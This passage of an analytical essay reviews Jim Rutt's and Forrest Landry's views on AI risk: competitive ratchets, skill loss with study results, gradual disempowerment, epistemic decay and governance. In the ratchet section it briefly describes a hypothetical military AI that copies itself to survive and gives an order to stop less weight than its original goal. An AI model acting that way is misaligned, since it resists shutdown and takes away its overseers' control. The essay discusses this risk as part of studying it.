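Rutt was nonetheless more hopeful than Schmachtenberger. He told Greenberg that Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris, a technology industry critic and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, underestimated how much AI would strengthen "the periphery". By this he meant people outside the big institutions, including those building alternatives to Game A. Personal computers, he said, had destroyed nearly every older computer company except IBM, and the internet had done the same to newspapers. He mocked the open letter asking for a six-month pause but signed it because he thought a pause would hold back only the largest companies, giving open models time to catch up.

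The criticism is only partly fair to Schmachtenberger. On Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, he said that people who refuse powerful tools lose any say in the future, so he too wanted outsiders to use them. He was less sure they could win. When Hagens asked whether small charities could build AI to serve all life, or whether armies and corporations would outcompete them, Schmachtenberger answered that, given the money and speed involved, "it doesn't look good".

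Landry also had doubts, telling Rutt that the internet had empowered the periphery at first, but that Facebook and Google had then centralized it again. Rutt's own list raises another difficulty, because an open model that helps a Game B community also helps a swindler. The best counterweight to the third danger, the speeding up of Game A, therefore worsens the second, deliberate misuse. Rutt didn't claim to know the outcome, and said only that the periphery had to get good at AI "in a hurry".

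### Landry's objections

In the March 2023 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry counted acceleration as a form of inequity and cited the arrival of textile machines as a precedent. When the machines displaced workers, the factory owners kept the profits. He expected the same result from AI because AI systems are also expensive and hard to understand.

Rutt replied that society could own the machines. He thought central planning had failed in the twentieth century partly because nobody could calculate what to make and how much, and that AI might do this calculation while people chose the goals. Landry asked how anyone would know that the planning system wasn't quietly favoring itself. Rutt said people would have to watch it carefully, and Landry answered that whoever watched it would then hold the power. Landry had the stronger argument, but the exchange leaves the problem of acceleration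 unsolved, because even a society that shared its wealth perfectly could use up its fisheries and soil twice as fast.

Landry's own third category was substrate needs convergence, the gradual remaking of the world to suit machines. He had explained the mechanism, which resembles natural selection, two weeks earlier in his first Jim Rutt Show episode on AI risk. Rutt restated it with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 AIs of nearly human ability exist in 2050, and only a few tend to grow and improve themselves. By 2100 those few dominate because the others didn't spread. No AI needs to have this as a goal, and Landry said it could happen even if the machines were a tenth as smart as people.

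Rutt asked whether people could prevent it by staying in charge of design and supply chains. Landry thought such barriers would sometimes fail, and that each failure would make the machines slightly more able to persist. People would also have reasons to remove themselves from the work. Chip factories already keep people out of the cleanest rooms because they bring in dust and moisture, and Rutt admitted that he would rather smoke a cigar on the beach than shovel manure if a robot could do the shoveling.

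Landry used Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to argue that no technical fix could stop the process. According to the theorem, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behavior. He inferred that nobody could establish that an AI would be even 10 percent aligned for ten minutes. Rutt objected that engineers make bridges safe enough even though nobody can guarantee a bridge against every earthquake. He suggested sending a model a million test questions and studying the answers. Landry replied that an AI's output ends up on the web and in the training data for later models, so tests on current inputs may not predict later behavior.

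That reply is stronger than the appeal to the theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but it doesn't stop engineers from proving something about one program they designed with the proof in mind.

Rutt was least convinced by the predicted loss of habitat. He estimated that all the world's data centers would fit in perhaps 1,000 square miles, a tiny area compared with farmland. Landry answered that mines and pollution spread the damage well beyond the buildings, and that a single phone chip draws on resources from six continents. He also said that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's within 400 years. Rutt replied by quoting the economist Herb Stein's remark that if something can't go on forever, it won't. Landry's projection would require energy use to grow by more than 5 percent a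 year for the whole period, and world energy use has grown at roughly half that rate over the past century.

He proposed capping energy use at a continuous 4,000 watts per person, about the level he attributed to Portugal. For eight billion people that comes to 32 trillion watts, while the world now uses about 20 trillion. The cap would allow considerable growth, but it would rule out Landry's runaway. It would also need worldwide agreement, which multipolar traps make difficult. In June Rutt told Greenberg he wasn't too worried about habitat loss, since he doubted it would happen before a superintelligence arrived.

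### The ratchet

Rutt took one part of Landry's argument much more seriously: the claim that competition among companies and armies could act as a ratchet and eventually produce the superintelligence of Rutt's first category, even if nobody set out to build one. Each side would only have to make its systems a little more capable than its rival's, and neither could go back without falling behind.

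Rutt expected military competition to matter most. He thought an autonomous tank might be easier to build than a self-driving car, because its makers wouldn't care if it ran people over, and in 2023 he expected such tanks to be possible within ten years. Even if civilian companies agreed to slow down, the threat of war would keep governments racing. In a scenario Landry described, an army tells a machine to win a war and leaves it to work out how. Surviving and copying itself would both help, so it does both. By the time someone orders it to stop, there may be a thousand copies, and they may give the new order less weight than the original.

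The ratchet also matters if takeoff is slow. Even if AI doesn't reach superintelligence in an afternoon, competition can keep pushing it forward for decades until it does. Landry thought this would probably take a decade or two. He saw no way to stop the process once it began, so the only way he saw to prevent it was a collective decision not to start. Rutt jokingly suggested founding a religion that taught people electrons were dangerous, so that they would turn off all the electricity, and Landry conceded that this would work in the short term.

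## Loss of skill and shared knowledge, and how Rutt ranked the risks

The fifth risk on Rutt's 2024 list was that people would forget how to manage without machines. Turning off the electricity would be hardest on those who had forgotten. Rutt told Crowe on The Jim Rutt Show that this kind of loss was hardly new. Once people had fire, they chewed less, and their jaws and teeth shrank. Crowe had once tried a month without GPS and couldn't find anything in a town where he had lived for five years.

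Rutt's best example was the calculator. People who always use one stop multiplying two-digit numbers in their heads, which seems harmless when every phone has one. Rutt thought they had given up this skill on purpose but had also lost the ability to estimate, without knowing they had it. He had noticed that the younger people were, the harder they found it to agree quickly on the rough size of a quantity. For example, if half the people in a town of 25,000 buy a $3 cup of coffee every day, the town spends about $14 million a year on coffee. Someone comfortable with mental arithmetic can see at once that the total is closer to $10 million than to $1 million or $100 million, but someone who needs a device for every step may never try to estimate it.

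He thought the same might happen with writing. He used language models himself to copy edit his essays and find holes in the logic. A clever student would ask ChatGPT for an outline rather than a finished essay, have it fill in the outline, and then have it rewrite the third paragraph to add a point. Each step saves the student work but takes away practice. Outlining worried Rutt most, because it means breaking an idea into its parts. He wondered whether people who couldn't do that would only be "simulating thinking" about anything complicated. He didn't know whether anyone would be able to measure the damage.

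Rutt accepted AI writing as long as the person using it took responsibility for the text. Two days after ChatGPT came out, he gave it half a paragraph of instructions and had it write his resignation from an advisory board. He checked the letter and sent it without mentioning ChatGPT, because he considered himself responsible for every word. He thought a lawyer who filed a brief full of cases invented by a language model should probably be disbarred. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect writing skill. People who only review drafts get less practice at writing them, and reviewing well takes much of the same skill.

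### What the experiments found

Several studies have since tested parts of this argument. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving one by 127 percent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, and didn't realize they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving chatbot did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

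In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

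Both experiments measured people failing to learn something new. There is less evidence about experts losing a skill they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers adopted the system and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

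Other results are encouraging. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught active-learning class for 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time. They tested only two lessons.

Together these studies suggest that people are worse off when AI does the work for them, but can benefit when it makes them do the work themselves. A calculator only gives answers, so it fits the first case. But none of the four studies tested the most interesting part of Rutt's argument, that losing one skill damages another that seems unrelated. The idea that people who stop outlining also reason less well is still a guess.

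Rutt treated jobs as a separate and simpler problem. US unemployment had been below 4 percent for more than two years when he spoke to Crowe, and he wasn't sure that AI would reduce the total number of jobs. He expected inequality to grow, with educated people who work with words gaining over people who work with their hands. Early evidence partly conflicts with this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. If the decline continues, it will make capacity loss worse, since junior workers learn by doing the work that AI now does.

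### Losing control without losing skill

Rutt's 2023 version of capacity loss covered both the loss of skills and the loss of control over decisions, since it included Christiano's scenario of competing AIs running society. A driver who can't read a map lacks a skill but still chooses where to go. A loan officer whose bank always follows a computer's recommendation may be as skilled as ever but no longer decides anything. The two problems need different remedies, since more practice would help the driver but not the loan officer.

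Landry had described a similar loss of control to Rutt in March 2023, on The Jim Rutt Show. He said there were markets for physical labor, intelligence and reproduction, by which he meant what people need to raise families. In his view, machines were already stronger and more durable than people and were starting to compete on intelligence, and they had never needed people for reproduction. As people became less useful to the economy, there would be less and less to stop technology from growing for its own sake. Rutt answered by describing "fully automated luxury communism", in which machines provide for everyone and people are free to sing, dance and play the banjo.

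In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why that leisure might not be secure. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, quit or refuse an order. If AI does all the work, that influence disappears, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power. Any company or state that keeps people involved out of principle risks losing to one that doesn't. A company that grows rich by replacing people can then lobby for laws that suit it, so the loss of influence spreads from the economy to politics.

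People with excellent AI advisers might well notice what was happening, but stopping it would require an agreement among rivals. The multipolar traps behind Rutt's acceleration risk make such agreements hard to reach.

### Sludge and epistemic decay

Rutt feared that epistemic decay would eventually leave the public unable to judge facts or choose a direction for society. The decay begins with a flood of sludge, and Rutt's example was a web page that Crowe had once read at length, looking for a recipe that never appeared. Language models make such pages cheaper to produce. They also let propagandists write many versions of a false story, each for a different audience. Later models then train on a web containing all this material. Rutt pointed to the COVID pandemic, after which people thought about vaccines completely differently, and expected language models to make the next such episode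 worse.

The flood has started. Graphite (2025), a search marketing firm, ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from a large archive of the web. It found that by November 2024 AI was producing more new articles than people were, although AI's share then leveled off at around half. But it also found that people had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's results, so readers see much less sludge when they search than the total suggests.

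The effect on later models is less certain. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each model trains on the previous model's output, the models first lose rare information and eventually produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that this collapse doesn't happen if the AI text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. The web is closer to the second case because most of the old text is still there. But a model can still learn a falsehood that someone has repeated on thousands of pages, which is nearer to what Rutt feared than collapse is.

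Rutt returned to his worry about shared knowledge after the 2024 list, in an essay published on 15 October 2025, *Psyop, Insanity, or...? Peter Thiel, the Antichrist, and Our Collapsing Epistemic Commons*. An epistemic commons is the body of knowledge and standards of evidence that a society shares. The essay responded to a *Washington Post* article about four lectures on the Antichrist by the investor Peter Thiel. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a tech and climate regulator". Such lectures don't require a language model, so the example fits Rutt's general worry about public reasoning better than it fits a list of AI risks.

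### The filters that did not arrive

Rutt modeled his remedy on spam filters. He recalled that in 1995 and 1996, sending email had become so cheap that a scam letter could pay off if one person in 100,000 fell for it, and email seemed at risk of becoming unusable. Then programmers learned to identify spam from the statistics of its text. Rutt wanted a personal AI agent to do the same for everything a person reads online. It would remove the junk, summarize the rest and include a few things its owner hadn't thought to ask for.

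He also expected filters to make sludge less profitable. Suppose an article costs a dollar to write and earns a tenth of a cent per reader. It needs 1,000 readers to break even. If a language model writes it for one cent, it needs only ten. But if a filter hides it from 99 out of every 100 people, it has to be aimed at 1,000 people to reach those ten. So a very good filter could roughly cancel the advantage that AI gives to advertisers' junk. It would do much less against propaganda, because a government or political party spreading a story doesn't need to break even.

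In 2023 Rutt first told an acquaintance that within 90 days the most advanced users would refuse to deal with any platform their agents couldn't plug into. When he talked to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking, he instead predicted a few examples within six months and general use in "probably" two years, or about June 2025. That did not happen. In March 2024 he told Crowe that such agents would help "when those become available". In an undated episode of The Jim Rutt Show with Alex Fink, founder of the news-filtering service Otherweb, he still called the agent a trillion-dollar opportunity for somebody younger.

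Fink's Otherweb could judge articles well enough, but it left out every site with a paywall, and its connection to Twitter had stopped working. Rutt agreed that copying material from platforms without permission would fail, because the platforms could block it faster than anyone could restore it. He proposed paying the platforms instead. A luxury service would charge $500 a month and offer Facebook $10 a month for each user, five times the $2 he thought Facebook earned. Fink doubted that a platform would sell access to a company that meant to replace it.

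Rutt's figure was also much too low for the customers he had in mind. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported revenue of about $68 per user in the United States and Canada for the last quarter of 2023, or about $23 a month. A $500 service could cover that amount, but a cheap one for the general public couldn't.

The comparison to spam is also imperfect. *personal information firehose*, a proposal for a similar filter, points out that most people agree about what counts as spam but not about which news or posts are worth reading, and that their own preferences change. Better AI helps with this, and some enthusiasts now build agents for themselves. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes an effort to connect Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp, Twitter and many other services using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The project, which it calls "ridiculously ambitious", is a long way from a product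 in general use.

Rutt had wanted an agent that worked for the reader and got rid of advertising. The extra layer that people got between themselves and the web came instead from search companies, including Google, one of the world's largest advertising companies. Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent when it didn't.

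This is close to his 2023 worry about people living further from reality, which he linked to alienation. On Clearer Thinking he repeated an idea from Peter Wang, head of the software company Anaconda, that people far removed from the physical world spend their time on decisions that don't matter, such as choosing among 200 shampoos. A hunter-gatherer, by contrast, might starve after moving camp to the wrong place.

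### Which risk came first

Rutt gave different answers at different times about which danger was greatest, and much of the difference comes from the questions he was asked. How soon a harm will come, how likely it is and how bad it would be are separate matters, and his interviewers asked about different ones.

| Date | What he was discussing | What he said | What he was mainly judging |
|---|---|---|---|
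| March 2023 | Whether current AI could act on its own | AI inside multipolar traps is "where the real danger comes in" | Where harm would come from without AGI |
| June 2023 | Which risk concerned him most | He wouldn't choose one, but put removal from reality "pretty high" and habitat loss lowest | A mixture of how soon and how bad |
| March 2024 | Which risks were more likely, and how to prioritize them | Misuse is "happening right now", but epistemic decay with outdated government is "our number one risk" | How soon, then how likely |
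| October 2025 | A book about human extinction | He took the issue "with the utmost seriousness" | How bad |

Rutt's 2024 and 2025 statements are compatible. In 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show, he ranked epistemic decay first as a cause of "a very major screw up", which is far less severe than human extinction. Earlier in that conversation, he had called takeover "the high end existential risk". In 2025, he told Soares how seriously he took extinction to assure listeners that his hard questions didn't mean he dismissed the danger. He had recommended his essay on the epistemic commons at the start of that episode.

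One person can hold both views. Suppose one disaster has a 2 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and another has a 50 percent chance of killing ten million, which amounts to five million. The second is 25 times as likely, but the first has 32 times as many expected deaths. Rutt gave Crowe no probabilities, so nobody can do this calculation for Rutt's list.

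Acceleration also fell less in Rutt's ranking than it seems to have. In March 2023 he had just said that current AI was unlikely to develop agency, so he was comparing acceleration with machines acting on their own. A year later he still thought acceleration was "perhaps existential". He had doubted the loss of habitat from the beginning, so he didn't change his mind when he dropped it.

Two changes in Rutt's ranking do look real. Removal from reality was near the top in 2023 and absent in 2024, while epistemic decay rose. He had talked about sludge at length in 2023, when he expected filters to be in general use within two years. By March 2024 he was still waiting for them, which may be why the danger looked so much worse to him, though he didn't say so.

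### Government as the condition for everything else

Rutt told Crowe that unless people fixed government, they had "very little hope" of dealing with any of the other risks. Most of his remedies depended on government, including laws against scams, better-trained police and public money for safety research. Somebody would also have to decide whether the most powerful models should be open. But he had watched members of Congress question technology executives about social media, a much simpler subject, and concluded that the members didn't understand it at all. When he asked Crowe how likely a US senator was to make intelligent decisions about the risks on his list, they agreed that the chance was practically zero.

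Rutt blamed the system more than the politicians. The US Constitution dates from 1787, when, by his account, the country had three million people, its largest company had 100 employees, and a message from New York took five or six weeks to reach London. Epistemic decay makes this problem worse because voters who can't judge what is true are less likely to choose good leaders or support sensible reform, so he combined the two into a single top risk.

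His diagnosis fits the United States better than Europe. Two weeks before the episode came out, the European Parliament had approved a comprehensive AI law, which showed that a legislature could act. It didn't show that a legislature could keep up, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the law's main requirements.

Rutt and Crowe discussed two possible solutions. The first was to let AI write the laws. Crowe objected that this would hand power to the thing they were worried about. Rutt hoped it wouldn't be necessary but said it might be. It would also be a clear case of people giving up control. The second was to design a new political system that would bring better people into office, though Rutt didn't say how it would choose them.

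Rutt was more specific about small communities. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 284*, his Game B colleague Jordan Hall argued that the commons, the things a community looks after together, should govern AI instead of the state or the market. Rutt suggested that people agree on the shortest possible list of principles, perhaps four or five. Local groups could then try different ways of living and tell one another what worked. He admitted that this would be much harder for groups of more than about 150 people, which is a serious limitation for AI because the most important decisions involve whole countries.

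Rutt didn't expect reform to come early. He told Crowe that people usually muddle through and do what they must at the last minute, but that with some of these risks they might misjudge when the last minute was.
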